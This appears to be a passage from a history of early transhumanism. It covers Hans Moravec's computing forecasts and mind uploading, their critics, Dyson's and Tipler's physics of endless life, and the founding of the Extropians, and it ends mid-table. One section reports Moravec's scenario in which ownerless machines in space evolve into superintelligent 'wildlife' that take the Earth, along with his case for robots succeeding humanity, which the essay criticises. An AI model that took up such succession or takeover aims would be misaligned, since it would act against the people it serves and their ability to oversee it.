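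He also plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900, and found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. If that continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion calculations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The personal computer date follows from the curve, since it required a millionfold improvement, which takes forty years at that rate. The supercomputer date was a little optimistic, because it required a ten-thousandfold improvement, which takes about 27 years.

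With this method, even a large mistake about the brain barely moves the date. If the brain needs *k* times as much computing as Moravec thought, and the curve holds, the date slips by

(20 ÷ 3) × log₁₀ *k* years.

Moravec's dates would slip by less than seven years if his estimate of the brain's computing power were ten times too low, and by twenty years if it were a thousand times too low. Disputing his biology therefore made little difference to his dates unless critics also thought that computing prices would stop falling, or that AI lacked something other than computing power.

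Moravec later raised the estimate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume alone and got 100 trillion. He reasoned that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should get the most computing out of each unit of volume. Anders Sandberg, then studying computational neuroscience in Stockholm, objected in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is too specialised to represent the rest of the brain. He counted signals between columns of cells in the cortex and got a figure a hundred times higher. Moravec replied that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". On Moravec's older curve of growth in computing power, computers would take about thirteen more years to reach Sandberg's figure.

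Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's power to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody has measured that efficiency, and one thousandth would sound just as plausible. An ordinary phone can now run a program that would beat Kasparov with far less computing than Deep Blue used, so skill at chess doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing.

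### How the dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) looked back over thirty years of his own estimates. The table combines his account with the dates in the book and the 1998 paper.

| When he made the estimate | Instructions a second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | About 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
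| End of the 1970s | About 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the kind of effort that went into weapons | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A supercomputer, then a personal computer | Before 2010, then 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | The 2020s |

Until 1988, the target date slipped by more than a year for every year that passed. It then held steady, even though the 1998 estimate required ten times as much computing, because computing prices had begun to fall faster. By Moravec's figures, the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every two years until about 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made similar curves famous.

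Moravec blamed his failed early predictions largely on money. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the computers AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second. Computers got cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, and researchers went from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. In the 1998 preface to his next book, he wrote that his earlier call for someone to spend billions of dollars on hardware for one humanlike machine was implausible.

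AI companies did spend billions in the 2020s, and Moravec's 1998 paper explains well why that could be profitable. One robot can copy what another has learned, while an animal has to learn everything for itself. A supercomputer at the factory could therefore train a program once, and much cheaper machines could run the copies. Moravec still expected AI research to wait for cheap computers, since nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people cost so much less.

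The hardware forecasts have held up well. Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and by 2004 the cluster had passed ten trillion operations a second, six years ahead of the book's forecast. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card at $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, that can do just over 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That meets the revised target, but only for calculations that split into thousands of parallel parts. A personal computer's main processor, which is closer to what Moravec measured, still manages less than a trillion instructions a second. Memory is further behind. Moravec thought that a brain stores about 100 trillion bytes, one for each connection between neurons, which is about three thousand times the Nvidia card's 32 billion.

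### What he predicted about minds

A computer as powerful as a brain may not be intelligent, so Moravec made a separate forecast about intelligence. In the book, he expected robots around 2038 to reason astonishingly better than people and to see and move about as well as they do. He linked this to his forecast of computing power by arguing that AI programs improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. Chess, speech recognition and the reading of printed text had all followed that pattern.

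The economist Robin Hanson replied that Moravec had picked fields that many researchers avoided because the work needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help there. Hanson added that if computing power determined how fast AI progressed, a funder should dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

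Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers have computers whose power doubles every year, and they reach human-level AI in year 20. If the funder sacks seven-eighths of them, those who remain get eight times the power and could finish in year 17. With only ten left, the hardware is ready in year 14, but ten people cannot do enough trial and error. He conceded that other shortages would matter in extreme cases, but maintained that computing was the "pacing factor" in practice.

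Later events mostly favour Moravec. Neural networks, which imitate the connections between neurons, existed in 1988 but became powerful only when researchers could train them on vastly more hardware. A large reservation is that they also needed the enormous amount of human writing that had built up on the internet, which is the sort of knowledge Hanson had in mind.

Moravec misjudged how machines would become intelligent. In 1989 he compared the learning of neural networks to that of slugs, and he expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that see and move. But networks trained on text learned to write programs and prove theorems while household robots still had trouble doing laundry. Moravec had explained why this might happen. He called reasoning the "thinnest veneer" on a billion years of inherited skill at sensing and moving, which is why programmers found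 it easier to teach a machine chess than to make it pick up the pieces. He also wrote that by about 2030 robot makers would be able to buy "superb intellectual capabilities" wholesale from the AI industry, and companies were selling something like that by 2026.

His timetable for robots has fared worse. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec predicted machines with the abilities of a lizard by 2010, followed by a mouse, a monkey and, by 2040, a human being. The lizard stage needed five billion instructions a second, which cheap phones have exceeded for years, and it was supposed to produce a robot that could do almost any simple chore. No such robot is in common use. Moravec had said it would count against him if robots still lacked some skills once their computers matched a whole brain. The lack of robots that can do housework suggests that they needed more than computing power, though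 they may only have lacked practice and better hands.

### The operation

In the 1970s Moravec had imagined replacing a brain about a hundred neurons at a time. In *Mind Children* a robot surgeon works in layers, while the patient is awake with only the skull anaesthetised. The surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the brain. The hand is covered in microscopic instruments and connected by cable to a computer. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that imitates the layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, a screen shows where their outputs differ, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the outputs almost match.

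As in the earlier version, the patient uses a button to test the program, and once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue. The hand sinks to the next layer, and the process repeats until the skull is empty. When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens the eyes of a new body in "the style, color, and material of your choice".

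Pressing the button can reveal errors in the program, but it can't show that an accurate program feels anything. If the program sends exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the rest of the brain will carry on as before, and the patient will report no difference even if her experience has changed.

*Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) offers other methods "for the squeamish". A machine could scan the whole brain at once and build a copy. Or surgeons could cut the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain and route its signals through a computer, which would learn the person's ways of thinking and take over as the brain failed. In a third version, people would wear a computer that observed them through the prime of life until it could imitate them perfectly. That version requires the most faith, since the computer would mostly copy what the person said and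 did, and many different minds might produce the same behaviour.

Afterwards, the person can think faster by turning up a control marked "speed". At the thousandfold speed-up that Moravec had already imagined in 1976, a cup's one-metre fall would seem to last seven and a half minutes instead of less than half a second, and he pictured using the time to research whether to catch it. A month would feel like 83 years. Moravec thought such a person would first want to change their capacity for boredom, so that it set in much later than it does in even the most extreme intellectuals, and would then need more memory.

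*Mind Children* develops the 1976 essay's ideas of spare copies and traded memories in more detail. Copies of a person could live separate lives and later pool their memories, with each memory labelled by the body it came from. The temptation to swap one's own skills for other people's better ones would be "overwhelming", so in the long run people would remember mostly what had happened to others.

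### Whether the copy is you

The obvious objection is that the patient has died and a machine now believes it is her. Moravec stated this objection fairly in 1986. If copying destroys the original, it kills her, and it is no comfort to her that an impostor explores the universe under her name.

He thought this objection rests on "body identity", the view that a person is a particular piece of matter and survives only while that matter holds together. He proposed "pattern identity" instead, which defines a person as the pattern and process in the head and body. On this view, a person survives as long as the process continues, and "the rest is mere jelly". In the book he supported this by noting that living bodies constantly replace their own material while the person goes on.

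Moravec illustrated the difference between the two views with science fiction's matter transmitter, which takes a traveller apart, sends a description by radio and builds a duplicate from fresh atoms. On the body view, this kills the traveller. On the pattern view, the traveller survives, even if two receivers pick up the signal and two travellers step out. Moravec compared the two travellers to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message no matter how many copies of the book are printed.

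Moravec added that people, unlike messages, change, so two copies of a person become different people as their lives diverge. He argued that destroying one copy at the moment of arrival would kill nobody, because the other could still think and do everything the first might have, but that destroying one a year later would be murder. He couldn't say where the line falls between the two, and compared this to the question of when a foetus becomes a person. He thought a recent backup would save most of someone, and he dismissed any remaining fear of death as an "evolutionary hangover" from having only one copy.

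Moravec assumes his conclusion when he compares a person to a message. Burning one copy of a book leaves the text unharmed because nobody cares which copy they read. But someone facing execution might care a great deal which copy of her is about to die, and a duplicate waking up elsewhere doesn't obviously give her anything to look forward to. Defenders of the body view have trouble too, since they must explain why replacing atoms slowly is harmless but replacing them quickly is fatal. Moravec showed that the ordinary idea of a person breaks down when copying is possible, but he didn't show that his replacement is right.

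### Two hopes that pull apart

Moravec had two hopes for the future. In the first, machines carry on human culture after people are gone. He called this future "postbiological", with humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In the second, people join the machines. He saw little point in living for aeons if he had to spend them "staring stupidly" at superior minds while they explained their discoveries in baby talk, and he saw uploading as a way to avoid this. His essay *The Age of Robots* combines the two hopes, saying that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view.

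The first hope could satisfy a reader who mainly wants someone to explore the universe, but a reader who mainly wants not to die needs the second, which Moravec's later work undermines.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines a future in which AIs and uploaded people share a computer network and trade goods and ideas for the memory and computing time they need. He estimates that storing a human mind takes less than 10¹⁵ bits, but that simulating the body and surroundings that keep it sane takes a thousand times more. An equally clever AI needs no simulated body, so it could use about a thousandth of the memory. Moravec compares the uploaded person to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

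To compete, the person drops the simulated body and keeps only the sensations she notices. Next she buys faster replacements for some of her innermost mental processes from the AIs. Each purchase makes sense, but the result is a clear and powerful mind that "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Pattern identity, the view that a person survives only as long as her pattern does, makes this worse. It implies that she survives the operation, but it no longer implies that she survives once she starts trading away parts of the pattern.

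Moravec had accepted in 1986 that an immortal can hope only for "a limited continuity over the short run". He thought competition would mould every mind to the same "distant and mysterious specifications", so it made "no ultimate difference" whether machines went on alone or in partnership with uploaded people. He imagined the end as a single civilisation spreading outward from the Sun, in which fragments of people, dolphins and squid combine and separate like ripples. Personal death would still happen but would lose "its poignancy".

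All this assumes that nobody restrains the competition. A law guaranteeing every uploaded person enough memory to live on would remove most of the pressure. Moravec did consider similar laws for people who stay in their bodies. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's (1995) profile for *Wired*, Moravec predicted that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. Platt objected that the companies might cheat and that the arrangement seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he called writing those laws the most important thing humanity would ever do.

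He also described how they would fail. A company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space with no one in charge. The machines there evolve into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and eventually want the Earth. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He refused to call it a demise because, in his view, the robots would continue humanity as each generation of children continues the last.

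The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds, because children don't usually kill their parents to inherit from them. According to Platt, Moravec also expected the robots to keep many human priorities and values, which is hard to reconcile with his view that competition would determine what every mind becomes. If it does, the robots' descendants may not care about anything people care about, even though they came from humanity. Present-day defenders of succession face the same difficulty.

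As a further consolation, Moravec told Platt that such powerful minds could reconstruct all of human history atom by atom, and so were more likely than anyone's biological children to bring the dead back to life.

### The critics

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's former adviser, read the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) advised the press to publish the book because it would stretch people's imaginations, but he wanted Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking. In his notes he called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He had long held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, so he was perhaps especially unlikely to see the projections as the main argument.

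In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, the novelist and poet Brad Leithauser (1989) called *Mind Children* "tonic" and "thought-provoking on every page". He noticed that Moravec first put "pain" and "pleasure" in quotation marks when describing a robot's warning and success signals, then dropped the marks and wrote as if a machine felt both. Leithauser also wondered whether a human being who never died would still be human: "On the day when man makes himself immortal," he suggested, "he makes himself extinct."

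The mathematician Roger Penrose attacked the book in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He found the brain operation horrific and thought it might gradually kill the patient. A patient may not notice the loss of a small piece of cortex, and as the surgeon removes more, less of the patient remains to notice anything. The patient's awareness could fade while the computer continued to answer the surgeon's questions.

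Penrose also complained that Moravec treated a disputed assumption as settled. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer might reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious. If Searle was right and people followed Moravec's advice, Penrose wrote, "insentient robots" would rule the planet. This objection threatens both of Moravec's hopes, because if it is correct, humanity's robot heirs would experience nothing and people who uploaded their minds would be dead. Moravec later told Platt that nobody could prove a robot wasn't conscious if it seemed to be and said it was. That is true, but it is a poor reason to risk the whole human race on the assumption that such robots are conscious.

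Penrose went further than Searle. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he had argued that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can carry out, and he concluded in the review that computers would never achieve genuine understanding, insight or intelligence. The moderator of an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology, who described himself as a "candidate uploader", was delighted that this claim could be tested: "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong". AI systems now find original proofs in research mathematics, the field from which Penrose drew his main examples, which is strong evidence against his claim about intelligence. The proofs don't settle whether machines can be conscious because, as Alan Lovejoy (1990) pointed out in the same discussion, people can test a machine's behaviour but have no comparable test for consciousness.

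Penrose had a stronger case when he complained that Moravec mixed established science with fantasy. Moravec suggested in the book that future computers could recover the dead in full detail by running the laws of physics backwards. Penrose called this a total misconception, because nobody could ever measure the present state of the world accurately enough.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, condemned the book more harshly, saying, according to Platt, that it was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt doesn't give Weizenbaum's reasons, but his family had fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, so he probably didn't make the comparison lightly. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told Platt that Moravec was beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, and said he meant it as praise.

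Moravec replied to some of this in *Mind Age*, a sequel that Bantam cancelled. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, the reviewer Tom Easton (1997) quotes him as saying that among many nice reviews "an angry few" had used words like "horrific" and "immoral". Following the form of Alan Turing's 1950 paper, Moravec answered the objections to thinking machines one at a time, including the objection that they must be impossible because the consequences would be too dreadful. He was right that dreadful consequences don't make something impossible, but this doesn't answer critics who call a plan immoral, since they may well believe that it could work.

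He gave Platt two conflicting answers about whether people should want this future. He said the market would leave everyone free to buy a robot or not, but he also said that people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", because progress happens to people whether they like it or not. If progress can't be stopped, deciding whether to buy a cleaning robot gives a householder little choice about this future.

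### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky, who had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, brought Drexler's and Moravec's ideas together for a wide audience. In his *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argues that medicine alone cannot let people live as long as they want. The average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum still seemed to be near 115, although Jeanne Calment of France was already 119. Evolution favours those who reproduce early and does little to preserve them afterwards. So Minsky expected people to replace their organs one after another and finally their brains.

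Moravec thought the brain would be easier to copy than its complexity suggests. Each biological system has evolved to be unaffected by most of the detail in the parts beneath it, so a copy needs to reproduce only the effects that each part has on the others. A million molecular machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could build a trillion-part brain in about seventeen minutes. The memories might take up little room. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on learning and found that people retain no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, twelve hours a day for a hundred years comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. But this counts only what people can later recall, and Moravec had allowed up to 10¹⁵ bits for the whole mind.

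When Minsky tried these ideas on several audiences, at least three-quarters of people seemed to feel that lives were already too long. They asked whether living five hundred years wouldn't be boring. His scientist friends said they could use many centuries. Minsky found it worrying that so many others were resigned to dying.

In "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" (1994), Marvin Minsky answered "Yes, but they will be our children" and credited Moravec with the idea. He saw no sense in speaking of "us" and "them", because people would become machines themselves as they replaced parts of their bodies and brains. But the distinction would still apply to anyone who refused the replacements or died before they were available.

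Minsky differed from Moravec on whether anyone could choose what the heirs would be like. Moravec expected competition to determine their traits. Minsky asked what the mind children should know, how many of them people should make and "who should decide their attributes", and he admitted that no popular system of ethics was yet adequate for answering these questions.

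## 1979 to 1999: physicists ask whether life could last forever

Whether a mind as vast as the one Moravec imagined could last forever depends on what the universe can supply. Several physicists tried to work this out, but their answers apply to only one of three hopes that readers of this literature tend to confuse with one another.

One hope is to stop ageing. An American aged twenty has roughly one chance in a thousand of dying within a year, so someone who stopped ageing at twenty would live about a thousand years on average before dying from an accident, murder or infection. Another hope is that civilisation lasts for billions of years. For that, people must avoid destroying themselves and leave the Earth before the Sun grows too hot, in about a billion years. A third hope, that experience never ends, requires much more, because even a civilisation that made no mistakes could run out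 of energy, and all thought would then stop.

### Cold, slow minds

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, thought endless experience was possible. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) wanted to calculate how the universe would end as seriously as others had calculated how it began. He assumed that the universe will expand forever, that protons never decay, and that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. Moravec makes the same assumption about consciousness in his case for uploading. Dyson conceded that if consciousness does depend on the brain's material, life will always need warmth and liquid water, and will end when the fuel runs out.

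His central idea was a scaling rule. Suppose engineers copy a creature so that every energy in its body is smaller by some factor, and put the copy in surroundings that are colder by the same factor. Dyson proposed that the copy would live the same life, only slower. (Chilling a lizard doesn't do this, since each temperature needs its own design of body.) If *T* is the temperature, then

thoughts per second ∝ T, and power used ∝ T².

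As a creature cools, its power use falls faster than its speed of thought, because each thought produces a fixed amount of disorder and the energy needed to get rid of it is proportional to the temperature. At half the temperature, the creature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy.

The creature must also radiate its waste heat into space, which limits how far it can cool. Dyson proved that the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate at low temperatures falls as the cube of the temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat the creature produces to a quarter, but it cuts the most the creature can radiate to an eighth. By his formula, the lowest workable temperature for a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's living matter, is about 10⁻²¹ degrees above absolute zero. Because the society could not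 cool any further, it would keep using energy at some minimum rate until its store ran out.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. A sleeping society produces almost no heat, but its radiators keep working. If the share of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature, its average heat output also falls as T³, and the radiators can shed it.

In his worked example, the temperature falls as the 3/8 power of the age of the universe. When the universe is 10,000 times as old as now, the society has cooled from 300 degrees above absolute zero to about 9.5, is awake for 3 per cent of the time and thinks at a thousandth of its original average rate. Its total number of thoughts grows only as the fourth root of time, so having ten times as many takes 10,000 times as long. But the total never stops growing, and the energy bill does. By the time the society has had *n* times as many thoughts,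 each one costs n^1.5 times less, and the sum

1 + 1/2^1.5 + 1/3^1.5 + …

never reaches 2.62, however many terms one adds.

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the humanity of his day would need a total of 6 × 10³⁷ ergs to survive forever. He compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, though at the Sun's actual brightness it is about four and a half hours.

Dyson thought immortality was hardly worthwhile if one had to erase one's past to make room for new experience. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up. He suggested storing information in continuous quantities instead, such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more and more digits as the stars moved apart. The capacity would grow without limit, though only as the logarithm of time. He admitted he didn't know whether a very cold creature could have anything like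 a muscle, an eye or a brain.

### Tipler's last second

Dyson spent little time on a universe that stops expanding and collapses. The idea gave him claustrophobia, and by his scaling rule life there would need infinite energy for a finite number of thoughts. Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, came to believe that life could last forever only in a universe that collapses. He developed the idea with the British cosmologist John Barrow in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he presented it as a proof that physics predicts God and the resurrection of the dead.

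Tipler argued that Dyson had wrongly assumed that a collapsing universe would shrink at the same rate in every direction. If it shrinks faster in one direction, radiation from that direction is hotter, and life can run engines on the temperature difference, as a steam engine runs between a hot boiler and cold air. The difference grows without limit as the universe shrinks, and so does the available power.

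A computer with enough power could have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time. Suppose it has a billion thoughts in the first half of the last second, another billion in the next quarter, a billion more in the next eighth, and so on. It would never reach a last thought, even though only one second would pass. Tipler also required its memory to grow without limit, because a machine with a fixed memory must eventually repeat itself.

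All parts of this computer must stay in contact, but in most collapsing universes light can't cross from one side to the other in time. Tipler borrowed a solution from the American physicist Charles Misner. The universe would shrink by a factor of about 70 in one direction while light circled it that way, then do the same in another direction, and so on endlessly. Misner had proposed this sequence for the beginning of time but abandoned it as wildly improbable. Tipler answered that life would steer the collapse, though it would first have to occupy the whole universe. He called the final state the Omega Point, a term from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

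Tipler believed resurrection would be possible because a computer with unlimited power could simulate the entire visible universe, including everyone who ever lived in it. Like Moravec, he relied on pattern identity to argue that an exact simulation of a dead person would be that person. Without that premise, the simulation would be only a convincing double. Resurrection also depends on the minds at the end of time wanting to bring back the dead, which cannot be proved mathematically.

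Physicists were mostly scornful. The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed the book for *Nature* under the title "Piety in the Sky", and *Colonising the Galaxies*, a philosophical study of Tipler's ideas, calls the review "extremely savage". In *Something to Offend Everyone*, York found the book stimulating but agreed that it challenged physics, theology and common sense.

The theory's physics is a more serious problem than its theology. Tipler's computer would have only a finite number of thoughts before the universe reached any given temperature. Infinitely many would therefore have to come later, when the universe was hotter and denser than any conditions in which physicists have tested their theories or know of anything that could store information.

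Tipler made predictions that others could check. He said the top quark, then undiscovered, would have a mass of 185 GeV, give or take 20, and experimenters at Fermilab soon found it at about 173 GeV. But he put the Higgs boson at 220 GeV, again give or take 20, and it was found in 2012 at 125 GeV. His theory also required the universe to be expanding at no more than 45 kilometres a second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years), and the measured rate is about 70.

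### The expansion speeds up

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they should be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This meant the expansion was speeding up. Physicists named the unknown cause dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space expands.

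This removed the collapse that Tipler needed. He had predicted that the universe was closed, meaning that space curves back on itself, and cosmologists had long taught that a closed universe must collapse. *Resource Letter* (2007), a guide to research on dark energy, explains that this rule fails when the expansion accelerates, so even a closed universe can expand forever.

The discovery at first looked like good news for Dyson, because his universe expands for ever. *The New York Times* published Wilford's (1998) report, *In the Light of Dying Stars, Astronomers See Intimations Of Cosmic Immortality*. Less than four years later, the same newspaper published *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, in which Overbye (2002) reported that even Dyson now admitted that "all bets are off".

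Krauss and Starkman, two physicists at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, made the debate less hopeful with *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999). They pointed out that a cosmological constant fills space with faint radiation whose temperature never falls. They later put this temperature at about 10⁻²⁹ degrees above absolute zero, and noted that Barrow and Tipler, among others, had found the same limit independently. Dyson's scheme works only if the energy needed for each thought keeps falling towards zero. A lowest possible temperature sets a minimum energy per thought, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

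By Dyson's formula, one moment of experience for the whole of humanity at 10⁻²⁹ degrees above absolute zero would take about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If people could turn the entire mass of the Sun into useful energy, they would have enough for some 10⁶⁶ such moments, or more than 10⁵⁸ years of experience at one moment a second.

Krauss and Starkman also argued that life could not last forever in any expanding universe. When the universe doubles in size, the density of matter falls to an eighth and the energy density of light to a sixteenth, so life could gather only a finite amount of energy. Hibernation would require an alarm clock, which would eventually break while everyone who could repair it was asleep. A finite system also has only a finite number of distinct states, so it can't have infinitely many different thoughts, and it has to erase old memories to form new ones, which uses energy.

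Dyson was delighted, since he thought it "much more fun to be contradicted than to be ignored". After two years of argument by email, Dyson (2001) concluded in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* that both sides were right about different kinds of life. Digital life, such as one of Moravec's uploaded minds, stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them. When it gets too cold to cross them, it freezes. Dyson's alternative was a cloud of dust grains held together by electric and magnetic forces, like the creature in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. The cloud expands as it cools, which gives every grain more possible states, so it never freezes. Dyson wrote that he would choose the cloud over a silicon chip every time.

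This answers the objection about finite states but not the one about temperature. An analogue cloud can't cool below the radiation around it either, and in an accelerating universe a cloud that keeps growing eventually becomes so thin that the expansion pulls it apart.

Dyson's idea is more likely to work if dark energy isn't constant. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), Freese and Kinney calculated that if dark energy thins out even slightly, at a steady rate, as space expands, the temperature of the radiation keeps falling faster than Dyson's hibernating life needs to cool. Life could then have infinitely many thoughts. But its memory would remain finite, because the accelerating expansion carries new building material out of reach, and they concluded that every individual would still be mortal.

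Recent observations have made this less hypothetical. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, which had mapped almost 15 million galaxies and quasars, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which exploding stars they included, and physicists usually require five. That September an overview in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) still treated the fate of the universe as open. Weakening dark energy wouldn't necessarily allow life to last forever. Stanford University's *'Runaway universe' may collapse in 10 billion years* (2002) describes models in which dark energy eventually reverses the expansion. The universe would then collapse, as Tipler's theory requires, but far too early for life to have filled it.

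### Doubling inside a sphere of light

Endless growth would reach physical limits much sooner than endless thought, and for a simpler reason. In chapter 10 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called it a fantasy even in space. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so after *t* years they can have spread at most *t* light years in every direction, and the volume of that sphere grows as t³. A population that doubles at regular intervals will eventually outgrow it.

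Suppose that five billion people, the world's population in the late 1980s, set out in all directions at the speed of light and double every 25 years, the rate Thomas Malthus observed in colonial America. Suppose also that stars are as common everywhere as they are near the Sun, that each is as bright as the Sun, and that people capture all their light. These assumptions all favor the settlers.

| Years from the start | Stars reached | People | Power per person |
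|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1 million | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| 1,000 | 17 million | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.2 trillion watts |
| 1,500 | 57 million | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 million watts |
| 2,000 | 134 million | 6 × 10³³ | 8.5 watts |

A human body uses about 100 watts, so people would begin to starve soon after 1,900 years of expansion. That fits Drexler's estimate of "one or two thousand years at most". Everyone would be very rich for many centuries, with little sign of trouble, even though the population would have been growing faster than the supply of stars since about year 100. Uploading would only postpone the end. If uploaded minds ran on a thousandth of the power, the population could double ten more times, which would take roughly 250 years.

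Computing power has a similar limit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who estimated that a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics would outperform an ordinary one by forty orders of magnitude. That is about 133 doublings, so if computing power doubled every two years, it would reach the limit in about 270 years.

Drexler expected most people who ever exist to live in settled places, far from any frontier, with resources that are large but no longer growing. He thought art and mathematics could keep changing without more matter, though he accepted that entropy would eventually end life. The "boundless expansion" that the Extropians adopted as a principle is therefore possible if it means spreading outward for a very long time, but not if it means steady percentage growth.

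Only two of the early transhumanists' hopes, endless experience and Tipler's resurrection, depended on the fate of the universe. A drug that stops ageing or a machine that makes cheap houses would work just as well in a universe that ends in 10⁵⁰ years. Nick Bostrom's later estimates of how many people might one day live assume finite resources. In *The science of eternity* (Prospect, 2002), the astronomer Martin Rees accepted a universe that could last "almost forever" and worried more about whether people would survive long enough to spread into it.

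## 1988 to 2000: the Extropians make optimism a principle

In 1988, people who wanted to live for thousands of years, settle space and perhaps become machines had to join separate groups. Cryonicists focused on surviving death, space societies on space settlement, and the Foresight Institute on molecular nanotechnology. That year, two graduate students in Los Angeles started a magazine for people who wanted all of these things. Its readers became a movement, the Extropians, who believed they ought to practise optimism.

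### From fifty copies to a cover story

Max O'Connor grew up in Bristol, the son of a builder and a secretary. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer* (McClellan, 1995), reported that O'Connor was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. He signed up while studying at Oxford, then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. There he met Tom Bell, a fellow student who wrote as Tom Morrow. They used the word "extropy", the opposite of entropy, for everything they wanted more of, including life, intelligence and freedom.

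The first issue of *Extropy* came out in August 1988 in 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* shows how closely the magazine followed the books of the time. O'Connor reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue, and later issues covered Drexler, Tipler and the economist Julian Simon. By the sixth issue O'Connor was signing himself Max More. He chose the name because he wanted "always to improve, never to be static", according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a history by the sociologist James Hughes.

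In 1990 the science writer Ed Regis portrayed these scattered readers as a group in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. The title refers to chickens that grew unusually strong after researchers raised them in a centrifuge at more than twice normal gravity. Regis wrote about Drexler, Moravec, the cryonicists and Keith Henson of the L5 Society, and he found them funny but took their arguments seriously. Max More later listed the book among the ten that newcomers should read first. The list also included *Engines of Creation*, *Mind Children* and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

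An email list followed in 1991. More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a later version of Hughes's history. They held the first conference, Extro 1, in Sunnyvale, California, in April 1994. Drexler spoke, and Moravec gave the keynote, telling an audience that hoped to live indefinitely that robots would inevitably supersede them. His paper *The Age of Robots* appeared in the proceedings. Four more conferences followed, the last of which, in 2001, responded to Bill Joy's warnings about technology.

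Regis attended Extro 1, and his article for *Wired* that October made the group much better known. McClellan went to a members' meeting in a Los Angeles flat the following spring. The group had T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that was meant to end in a leap towards the stars. He reported that the Institute occupied an upstairs room in More's apartment and had about 360 paying members, while another 500 people read the list. He called the group a cult, but added that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

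People now claim many famous names for the Extropians. The documents support some of these claims better than others.

| Person | What the documents show |
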